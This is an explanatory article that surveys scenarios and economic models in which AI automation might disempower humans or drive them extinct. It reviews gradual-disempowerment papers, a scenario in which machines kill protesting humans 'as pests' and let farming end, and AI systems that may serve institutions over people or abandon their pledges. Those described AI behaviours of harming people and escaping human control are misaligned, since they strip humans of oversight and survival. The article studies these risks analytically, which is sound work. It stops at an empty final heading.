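# Could an economy run by machines drive humans extinct through displacement and scarcity?

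## What displacement, disempowerment and extinction mean

Human extinction through economic displacement is a hypothetical outcome of automation in which nobody sets out to kill anyone. In this scenario, companies and governments replace workers with artificial intelligence (AI) and robots because the machines are cheaper or better. People lose their wages, and then their influence over firms and governments. Land, energy and food go to uses that pay better than keeping people alive, and eventually nobody is left. In the widely discussed paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how such a process could start and consider extinction a plausible result. By October 2026, the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

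One objection is that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived during the more than two centuries in which machines have been taking over human work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people remained necessary throughout, because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do. Employers needed workers and so had to pay them. Governments needed the same people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave even harsh rulers a reason to build schools and keep the population reasonably healthy. If machines could do nearly all of this, these reasons to pay people and look after them would weaken or disappear. It's unclear how much the history of automation applies to that situation, since all of it comes from a time when people were indispensable.

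*Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several other replies from sceptics, including that advanced AI would help people deal with the trouble as it arose, and that AI systems which are not scheming against humans are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on that scale. Some of the disagreement is about words, though. Kulveit and colleagues use "existential catastrophe" for any permanent loss of human control over the future, even if nobody dies, so a critic who replies that people would survive may not be contradicting them.

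### Four different outcomes

Displacement means machines doing work that people were paid to do, so that people's labour earns less or nothing. A translator who loses her clients to software has been displaced, even if she finds a better job the next month.

Gradual disempowerment is a broader process in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as these stop depending on human participation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild form from a severe one.

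In relative disempowerment, people keep or raise their living standards while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while people's share of income falls from nearly 100% to 2%. People would then have about twice as much income as before, but very little say over the other 98%.

In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs, even in an economy that is rich overall. If the human share falls to 0.2% during the same hundredfold growth, people have a fifth of what they had, and many cannot pay for food and heating. A shrinking share makes people poorer only when it shrinks faster than the economy grows. This arithmetic slightly understates the hardship, because the extra output may be of no use to a hungry person. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy where entertainment is abundant but some necessities are out of reach.

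Extinction means that no humans are left, either because everyone dies or because too few children are born for too long. Even mass death can fall far short of this. A famine that killed 99 of every 100 people would still leave about 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany.

### Wages, rent and the cost of staying alive

In a small bakery, the bakers' hours are labour and the ovens are capital, meaning things that people have made in order to produce other things. If bread sells well, somebody can build more ovens. Economists call the bakery's corner site a fixed factor, which is an input to production whose supply investment cannot increase. Farmland is the standard example. Rent is the income that the site's owner gets because the site is scarce. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since the monthly rent for a flat also covers the building.

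Suppose four bakers bake 400 loaves a day and five would bake 460. The fifth baker's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input, is 60 loaves. If each loaf brings in $2 after the cost of flour and fuel, the bakery can pay the fifth baker up to $120 a day without losing money. In a competitive market, where other bakeries are also hiring, the wage ends up close to $120.

Then a machine comes on the market that bakes 60 loaves a day and costs $30 a day to own and run. Any bakery can buy as many as it likes, so none will pay a person much more than $30 a day for the same work. Subsistence is the least income, or the least food, energy and shelter, that a person can live on. If subsistence costs $40 a day, the baker can no longer live on this job. The baker may find other work, but whether there is always other work is one of the main things economists disagree about.

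Rising costs can also squeeze workers, even if nobody's wage changes. If the operator of a data centre outbids farmers for wheat fields, rents and bread prices rise, and the cost of subsistence might go from $40 to $60. A baker who owns some of those fields would get richer, but most people live mainly by working. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century.

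### Five conditions for extinction

For displacement to end with nobody left, five things would all have to be true.

1. Machines can do all the work that a machine economy needs in order to keep running and to expand. This takes in mining, chipmaking, construction, power supply and repairs as well as office work. AI that can replace human workers in all tasks goes by the name of artificial general intelligence, or AGI; the physical work also requires robots.
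2. People lose their labour income, and they also lose, or never had, ownership and transfers. Ownership here means shares, land or machines that yield an income. Transfers are payments that nobody has to work for, such as pensions and welfare benefits.
3. The machine economy has uses for the same scarce resources that people live on, above all land, energy and water. Machines that ran entirely on things of no use to humans would leave the food supply alone.
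4. No owner, voter, government or AI system provides for people anyway. The motive doesn't matter: charity, law, habit or an AI system's training would all count as provision.
5. No group survives or recovers anywhere. That includes subsistence farmers, herders and islanders who buy and sell very little, and any survivors who could rebuild their numbers later.

Displacement alone requires only part of the first condition. Absolute disempowerment requires the first four conditions to hold to some degree, at least for the people who suffer it. Extinction requires the first four to hold for everyone, and it also requires the fifth.

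The chance that all five conditions hold depends heavily on how likely each one is once the earlier ones hold. As an illustration, if each had a 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%, but at 80% each it would be about 33%. These estimates should take into account that some conditions make others more likely. For example, people who have lost their wages and property have less bargaining power in politics, so the fourth condition is more likely once the second holds. Kulveit and colleagues emphasize links of this kind between the economy and the state.

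### How much of the work machines can do in late 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the first condition for work done at a computer. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including 3D animation, architecture and data analysis. Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the work a human professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

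The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. The higher score came from Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's previous Fable model at 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, so much of the rise came with a single release.

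That is very fast progress on a limited sample. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with other people, work whose results take time to show (such as improving a website's search ranking), and physical labour. The index therefore contains no farming, mining or construction. A machine economy would need at least the last two, so an agent could score 100% and still depend on people's physical labour for its electricity.

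Robots are further behind, though they are catching up quickly in simulation. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robot-control programs on 42 simulated tasks and ten of the programs on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. As of July 2026, the best program in simulation completed 8.8% of its trials, while experts steering the simulated arms by remote control completed 76%. On the real robots, the best program, π0.5, completed 12.8% and the experts 100%. π0.5 stacked bowls in six tries out of ten but never inserted a charger.

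The simulated result was out of date within months. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9% on the simulated tasks, up from 27.6% for the previous model. The company doesn't specify whether this is the share of trials completed or the benchmark's other measure, a score on which the best program in July got 13 and human experts got 80. Either way, most of the gap between programs and human operators in simulation has closed. Real robots are a harder test because simulators do not fully reproduce physical contact, motor errors and noisy sensors, as Chen and colleagues note.

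Experiments with general-purpose models on actual machines have had similarly mixed results. In August 2025 one of Anthropic's models, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to a four-legged robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the exercise with a newer model. It did everything the human teams had managed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team, but they added that this was far from solving robotics. In other tests, Anthropic found that a chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, move a plate from a counter to a stove, but that such models could not control humanoid robots without a separate program already trained for the purpose.

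Factories worldwide had a record 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China accounted for 59% of new installations. Most industrial robots are programmable arms on production lines. Outside factories, businesses received almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, nearly half of them for moving goods, according to the federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026).

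The world has more than three billion workers, which gives an idea of the scale, although a robot arm is not equivalent to a worker and some arms do the job of several. At 9% a year, the stock of industrial robots would take about sixty years to reach a billion, so meeting the first condition within a few decades would probably take much faster growth than factories have seen so far. Humanoid robots are one possible source of that growth because they could in principle do jobs designed for people. Their shipments quadrupled in 2026, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026), but most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms.

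## Published scenarios of an economy that stops feeding people

No economy has ever run without people, so much of the case for extinction rests on written scenarios. Three are detailed enough to compare with the five conditions. They largely agree that people could lose their jobs and influence, but they differ on why anyone would then die, and none explains in any detail why everyone would.

### Institutions that no longer need people

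Kulveit and colleagues spend most of *Gradual Disempowerment* on why institutions serve people. They distinguish explicit control, which consists of deliberate actions such as voting a government out or switching brands, from implicit alignment, which comes from the institutions' own needs. As long as institutions depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they look after people whether or not any official cares about them.

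Explicit control over firms and governments often works only because they need people. A strike hurts a firm that depends on its workers, but it does little harm if machines can do the same work. A boycott has the same weakness when most of the firm's customers are other automated firms. Votes might keep their force for longer, since the law counts them whether or not the voter is useful. But somebody has to carry out the result, and in this scenario more and more civil servants, police and soldiers are machines too.

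Competition drives the replacement of people by machines, even if nobody wants humans to lose influence. A factory owner who wants to keep her staff has to match the prices of a rival who has dismissed his. A general who wants human officers to approve every decision worries about an enemy who doesn't wait for human approval. Raising and training a worker also takes about twenty years, while running another copy of a program takes only more computing hardware.

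*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version for a machine-learning conference, describes how losses in the economy, culture and politics can reinforce each other. For example, a company that has grown rich from automation can pay for lobbying and for media that present automation as progress. Voters who believe this then have less reason to restrict the company.

Up to this point people might be powerless but comfortable. They become unable to meet their basic needs if machine businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or if the supply chains for human goods decay. The supply chains could decay even if machine businesses didn't compete for those resources. Suppose a fertiliser plant costs $100 million a year to keep open. That comes to $1 each if 100 million people eat food grown with its fertiliser, but $100 each if only a million of them can still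 pay, and at some point the owner closes the plant. Both mechanisms mainly threaten people who buy their food. A family that grows maize from saved seed loses much less when the plant closes, though it could still lose its land.

The last step, from hunger to extinction, takes up very little of the paper. The abstract argues in one sentence that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, that human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms, and that extinction or something similar could therefore plausibly follow. But survival takes far less than flourishing. A few million people living poorly would be enough to prevent extinction, and they would need very little land and energy compared with billions living comfortably. The abstract of *Position* doesn't mention extinction and ends with permanent disempowerment.

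Other writers end the scenario differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long. That may be right, but the claim needs an explanation of who would stop feeding people and why nobody else would step in.

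Kulveit and colleagues also compare people in the severe case to cattle on an industrial farm, because they would have so little say in decisions. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, since farmers feed cattle because they can sell the meat and milk, and people in this scenario have hardly anything to sell.

### Robots, solar panels and famine

Critch and Tsimerman do describe the deaths. Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, write for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?" By omnicide they mean the killing of all or almost all humans. In four of their five types of story, some state, institution, individual or AI system intends to kill. In the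 fifth, which they call unintentional omnicide, people die as a side effect of industrial progress. It goes roughly as follows:

- **2026:** Language models handle business correspondence in many sectors. Customers with a question get upset if they reach a human.
- **From 2027:** Humanoid robots become common as assistants at home and at work. In big cities they come to make up about 2% of the figures on the street.
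- **2028–2029:** Many people think of their robots as friends, and a growing number of jurisdictions eventually give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. Politicians all but promise to follow their AI advisers. Later, some countries let AI systems hold office themselves.
- **2030:** Unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They pledge to give their earnings to charity and to pay small dividends to the people who created and supported them. Robots soon do almost all paid work, and become the main consumers as well as the main producers.
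- **After that:** Humans are a minority of customers and voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing crops. Food supplies shrink, and in some places pollution rises that is toxic to humans and harmless to machines. People protest. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Within a few years of the worldwide abandonment of farming, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

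In the story, humans go from having a reduced role to dying when farming stops being profitable. By then the first two conditions are met: robots can do all the work, and people have lost their wages. Few people can live off machines they own, because some states have banned owning sufficiently intelligent robots as a form of slavery. The third condition is met because the machine economy takes the farmland, although whether it would need to is a separate, physical question. The fourth is met because robot voters outnumber human voters and the moral case for preserving humans has little influence.

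The fifth condition is missing. Critch and Tsimerman introduce the story as one in which all humans die, but it ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans". That could leave nobody, or several million people in places where solar panels are not worth building. The story doesn't cover herders, fishing villages or people with their own gardens. They could lose their land or clean water too, but that would need explaining.

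It's also unclear what happens to the robots' charitable pledges. In the scenario, robots earn most of the world's income by the 2030s and have promised to give it away. A small part of it might be enough to feed everyone, yet the people starve. Perhaps the robots break their promises or give the money to other causes. Either would be an important reason for the deaths, because it would mean that the robots' values had gone wrong as well as the economy.

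The story also includes violence. Nobody in it has the goal of killing humanity, and most of the victims die of hunger, but some people try to take back control and fail because machines kill them. An economy that starves people by outbidding them still needs force to keep them off the land. If the machines had refused to use it, the protesters might have got their fields back.

The early dates already look too soon for robots, since most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms at the end of 2026. A delay of ten or twenty years wouldn't change the argument, though it would give people more time to respond. Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

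### Critch's industrial dehumanization

Critch had described a similar process in 2024, which he called industrial dehumanization, and gave it a 50% chance of ending in extinction. He divided the economy into two parts. The machine economy consists of industries such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, which build and maintain machines. The human economy consists of industries such as health care, farming, education and entertainment, which serve people and are of no use to machines. Once the machine industries can supply each other with everything they need, they can keep growing while the human industries shrink.

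This process doesn't require any AI system to disobey its owner. Critch expects it to go ahead because between 1% and 10% of people will willingly tolerate it. He expects their power to grow as it advances, until they too are dead and machines have replaced them. He calls their attitude successionism, the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity within our lifetimes. Some hold it because they think humanity is harmful, others because they see AI systems as humanity's children, and others because they care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else.

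Critch estimates from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction to achieve other goals. This estimate relies on one person's impressions of acquaintances, and people who say such a thing in conversation would not necessarily act on it. Still, a small group could matter a lot if its members ran the companies that owned most of the machines.

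One commenter objected that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. On this view, the harder problem is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and that a particular policy would prevent it. The commenter argued that AI could help with both, and that a slow process would give it many years to do so.

The objection is convincing about today's distribution of power, but Critch's claim is about how power would shift. If firms grow faster by dropping everything that serves humans, the owners who are least troubled by this will hold a rising share of the economy. It's hard to say how far that would go, because these owners need food too and would keep at least some farms running for themselves and their families. Humans would go extinct only if the owners gave up even those farms or lost control of them. It is easier to imagine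 a few committed successionists giving up their farms than a whole class of rich people with children doing so.

Another reader asked why people would die of starvation, since machines that could run the entire economy could also produce weapons or accidents that killed everyone much faster. Critch agreed that extinction within the next ten years would most likely come from a loss of control over AI, and said that the industrial path could take until 2050. The industrial path therefore matters mainly if people have already avoided the faster disasters. In that case, they would probably have fairly obedient machines, which should make it easier to keep the food supply going if the people giving the orders want to.

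### Smaller harms and a final shock

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives unemployment a smaller role in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones. In the second kind, many lesser harms gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event it could once have survived causes a collapse.

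Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated images and propaganda have made it very hard for people to agree on facts, mass surveillance has spread through democracies, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids.

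Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits grids on three continents at once. Blackouts follow, already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Failing AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Lost wages are only one of many things that could kill people in Kasirzadeh's scenario, which ends with a real possibility of irreversible collapse and doesn't continue to the death of the last survivors. She still counts this as an existential risk because she defines the term to include an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential as well as extinction.

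The machine economy would also be at risk, because it runs on the grids that have just failed and people still do much of the work in this version of 2040. If the human and machine economies collapse together, nothing is left to outbid the survivors for farmland, so the third condition is not met. War, disease and the loss of modern farming could still kill a very large number of the survivors. But this is a different danger from starving beside a thriving machine economy, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

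Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so trouble in one region quickly becomes global, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to think a collapse could reach nearly everywhere, but a weaker one to think nobody could recover, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. Communities that buy little from outside, such as remote villages, also have less to lose if world trade stops.

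### Would people notice and resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people in these scenarios are much too passive. He examines the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh in detail and finds only positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next. Societies also have negative feedback, which counteracts change. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, they may vote for restrictions on AI, which would slow the job losses.

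Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which protesters destroyed threshing machines. He sees early signs of something similar today in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to corrupt training data, and the American screenwriters' demands in 2023 for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

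People might even react before the machines arrive. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to alter how AI develops. A prediction of disempowerment could prevent it if enough people believed the prediction and acted in time.

The historical examples only partly support Jedlička. They show that people resist, but he says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters were more successful and won limits on the use of AI, but the studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve much less, as Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers still need human labour.

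The charge of passivity is also too strong. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes protests, riots and wars, and her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for temporary recoveries. In her account of politics, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, which Jedlička doesn't discuss, people protest, fight and lose. Resistance doesn't succeed in any of these scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues deal with revolution only briefly, and assume that security forces with advanced AI could contain it.

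Jedlička accepts that this could happen. He writes that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment. He also warns against survivorship bias, which here means judging a danger only by the cases people survived. Societies have usually corrected themselves in time, but none has faced machines more intelligent than its members.

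Jedlička's critique leaves intact the pressure to replace people and their loss of bargaining power, but it undermines the assumptions that the decline would be smooth and the same everywhere. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ. For extinction, this may matter more than the prospect of revolt. A revolt would have to succeed, whereas humanity would survive if a single large country kept its farms for people and could defend them. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a country would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. That is a serious problem, but poorer and weaker countries often survive next to stronger ones.

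The scenarios also require people to lose the ability to act before they go hungry. Kasirzadeh compares gradual risk to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. The comparison is plausible for a slow loss of influence, which may be comfortable and hard to measure. It's much less plausible for famine, because everybody notices when food runs short, including soldiers, officials and the relatives of the rich.

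Kulveit has used the British monarchy to illustrate how an institution can lose power while keeping its formal role. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how they spend the money. A critic replied that kings did not lose their powers unnoticed, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The royal family also still has its palaces, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

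Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, doubts that all humans would lose power together. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a way of looking at two other risks: misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend, and power concentration, in which a few people end up in charge. He hasn't come across a version that disempowers everyone without relying on misalignment and is about as plausible as AI systems seizing power or helping someone stage a coup. He does think a version with moderately misaligned AI that doesn't seek power is distinct and worth some consideration.

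If Davidson is right, displacement alone would probably not cause human extinction, because the few people in charge would keep themselves alive, even if they let billions of others die.

Kulveit and others replied that formal power may not protect these people either. An AI system that faithfully serves a ministry or a company may end up serving the institution instead of the humans who nominally run it. Property is secure only as long as a state enforces it, and someone who lives entirely on investments cannot earn back lost savings as a worker can. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that rulers may knowingly make bad bargains, such as accepting a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over everything they own afterward.

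That last reply does offer a path from a few rich owners to none. But it assumes that nearly all of them accept such a deal, that none of their heirs can undo it, and that the AI systems that inherit everything have no interest in keeping people alive. By then the argument is about the machines' values rather than the economy, which is roughly Davidson's point.

### From a coherent story to a probability

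A coherent scenario can show that human extinction through displacement and scarcity is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that every step from an initial failure to the final outcome needs its own evidence. Good evidence that AI will take many jobs, for instance, adds very little to the case that farming will end. They hold extinction to a particularly demanding standard because people live in so many places and circumstances. Anyone who predicts it has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

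Added detail makes a scenario easier to picture and so more convincing, but it also makes the scenario less likely to be entirely right. A scenario can still get many details wrong without losing its main point. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, for example, solar panels could replace the crops even without the unionised robots. But extinction in the story depends on farming ending everywhere, because people would survive if it didn't.

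## Economic models of wages below the cost of living

The scenarios assume that people's work would eventually earn less than it costs to stay alive. In economic theory, this can happen even in a very rich economy once machines can do every task. Whether it would happen depends on a few assumptions, mainly about how scarce land and other natural resources are.

### Land and the value of a worker

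Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital, and W is land, which stands for all fixed factors. A is the level of technology. Each exponent measures how strongly its input affects output, so if a is 0.6, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output, just as adding a second identical Earth would.

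Differentiating the formula with respect to L gives labour's marginal product, and so the competitive wage:

wage = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Wᶜ = a × Y / L

In other words, a worker earns a fixed fraction of the average output per worker. If machines can do everything people can, they count as labour too, so L becomes the number of people plus the number of machines that can each replace a person.

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that the wage starts at $120 a day, like the baker's. The wage then changes as follows when machines make the labour force 100 times as large:

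| What grows | Daily wage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $120 |
| Labour ×100 | $19 |
| Labour and capital ×100 | $76 |
| Labour and capital ×100, technology up 58% | $120 |
| Labour, capital and land ×100 | $120 |

The wage drops to $19 when there are far too many workers for the available factories and tools. Barnett thinks something like this could happen soon after AGI arrives, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But the machines could build factories and improve technology, so the shortage of factories and tools might not last.

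The fall to $76 lasts as long as land is scarce. In general, multiplying both labour and capital by n multiplies the wage by n⁻ᶜ, where c is land's share of output, so the result depends heavily on c. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, puts the share of natural resources today at less than 5%. With c at 0.05, labour and capital would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before the wage fell from $120 to the baker's subsistence cost of $40. With c at 0.1 they would have to grow about 59,000-fold, and with c at 0.3 only 39-fold.

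On today's figures, scarce land would pull wages down very slowly. But the formula holds land's share constant by assumption. If machines are a poor substitute for land, that share rises towards 100% as the machine economy grows, and wages fall much faster. Trammell and Korinek consider such a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The formula also has only one good, so it treats food as no scarcer than anything else. That is probably too optimistic, because food takes more land than most goods. In the $76 case, the rent on a field rises 63-fold while the wage falls by more than a third, so a day's pay rents only a hundredth as much farmland as before. Better technology in general doesn't let a day's pay rent more land, since it raises wages and rents equally, but better crop yields would mean more food from each field.

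However, rents don't always rise with automation. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models people who divide their money between automated goods and a good in fixed supply. In this model, automation raises the rent on the fixed good only if real spending on the automated goods falls, which leaves people more money to bid for the fixed one.

### The missing floor under wages

Wages close to subsistence were normal for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution. In such an economy, which economists call Malthusian, population grows until scarce resources hold living standards at subsistence. But starvation also kept wages from staying below that level. If subsistence costs $40 a day and the wage falls to $35, some workers die and each remaining worker has more land to work with, which raises the wage back to $40.

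Barnett's most important point is that this floor disappears when machines can replace the workers who die. If a machine costs $10 a day to run, owners can put one in every vacant job, and they profit from adding more until the wage falls to about $10. A machine's upkeep could be lower than a person's for the same amount of work even if its hardware were no more energy-efficient than a human body, because it would get more done without tiring or losing concentration.

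In a Malthusian economy, famine limited itself because each death made the survivors' work more valuable. That safeguard against extinction would be missing in an economy with enough machines, where the survivors' wages would not rise even if half of humanity died.

Better technology can postpone the fall in wages for a long time. With c at 0.1, if labour and capital both grow by 10% a year, technology has to improve by only about 1% a year to keep wages level. Barnett therefore thinks wages may well hold up or rise for many years after AGI. The pessimistic prediction is about the long run, when physical limits stop technology from improving. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

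That calculation is convincing about the next 30,000 years, but it provides very little evidence about the next hundred. Barnett guesses that wages are more likely than not to fall below subsistence within a century. For that to happen, either technological progress would have to slow much sooner than the calculation requires, or machine labour would have to grow much faster than everything that makes it productive.

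### When human tasks run out

Barnett's formula describes an economy in which machines can already do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy might reach that point. They divide all work into small tasks and rank the tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Automation moves steadily up the ranking, starting with the tasks that need the least. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one makes the others more valuable.

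Automation at first raises wages in this model, because machines take over the easy tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable as the machines' output grows. Later, wages fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise quickly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85%. The fall is complete when machines can do 91% of tasks, even though only people can do the remaining 9%.

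New buildings and equipment make the remaining human work more productive, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of this race:

- **Business as usual:** Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and some tasks always remain. Wages rise indefinitely.
- **AGI in 20 years:** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything.
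- **AGI in five years:** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation:** AI quickly takes over a large part of all work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse and start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

Korinek and Suh define a wage collapse as a worker earning no more than a unit of capital that does the same work. With the parameters they list, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. That would be a disaster for most households, but a well-paid worker in a rich country could lose two-thirds of her pay and still afford food and shelter. The exact figure also depends on how much capital it takes to replace one worker, which the model assumes is one unit. The model is therefore better evidence that wages could collapse than that they would fall below subsistence.

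Fixed factors make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add one that receives 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual version, and after 25 years labor has lost its scarcity value. The final wage is 0.14 instead of 0.5 under the same interest and depreciation assumptions. Automated research, by contrast, can make wages grow very rapidly. Korinek and Suh expect both forces to matter but do not combine them in one model, so it's unclear which effect would be larger.

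A government could also slow automation, or a society could reserve jobs such as judge or priest for people. In the simulations, a slowdown keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. A slowdown would be hard to sustain if Kulveit and colleagues are right that countries that hold back on automation fall behind their rivals.

Wages can fall even if land is plentiful. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the locals. In that case, wages return to their original level once investment has provided everyone with tools. But if fully automated factories earn more than those with human staff, investors move their money to the automated ones, and the people who still have jobs work with less equipment. Where equipment accounts for a third of output in the human-staffed part of the economy, wages rise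 only if productivity there grows more than half as fast as the robots' productivity.

### The price of computing power

The economist Robin Hanson found in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) that wages could fall as fast as computer prices. A later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives the details. While computers are expensive, they do only a few jobs and make human work more valuable. Once it pays to build machines that replace people directly, investors keep building them until a worker earns no more than a machine, and wages then fall with the price of computers.

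Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years. At that rate, a wage of $120 a day would drop below $40 in just over three years. Meanwhile, world economic growth would rise from 4.3% to 45% a year. Hanson notes that wages might well fall below what humans need to live on if machines can be maintained for less.

The result changes if people insist on being served by other people. If work that only humans can do keeps a constant share of output, even 5%, wages rise along with the economy. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* expresses doubt that labour would keep its share, and adds that even if it did, most of that income might go to a few top entertainers.

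Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about labour's share of income. In this model, a worker is worth the computing power needed to do the same job. Machines eventually do all the work essential for growth, such as producing food and energy, while people may keep some less essential work, such as hospitality and crafts. As computing power grows, labour's share approaches zero. On the long-run estimates Restrepo cites, all human brains together would supply less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the world's computing power.

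Yet total wages are at least as high as before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to an island without AI and produced what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges work to produce as much as possible, so their pay in the AI economy must be at least as high as their old pay. This applies to workers as a group, and some of them could still lose a lot.

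Restrepo acknowledges, however, that the argument breaks down if production depends on finite resources other than computing power and human skill, such as land, because the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo and Hanson disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about these resources. Hanson assumes that adding more of every input brings diminishing returns, as it would if land were scarce. In Restrepo's model, computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and doubling both doubles output.

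Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. That would reassure landowners, but people with only a wage could still be worse off.

Physical work may keep people employed for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops Restrepo's assumption that cognitive and physical tasks are equally costly to automate. Seeing, moving and handling objects can take far more computing power than mathematics. If some essential physical tasks are expensive enough to automate, people keep doing them for a long time, and labour's share of income stays above zero. Recent progress in simulated robotics makes this less reassuring, but performance on physical robots is still much worse.

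### Newer models

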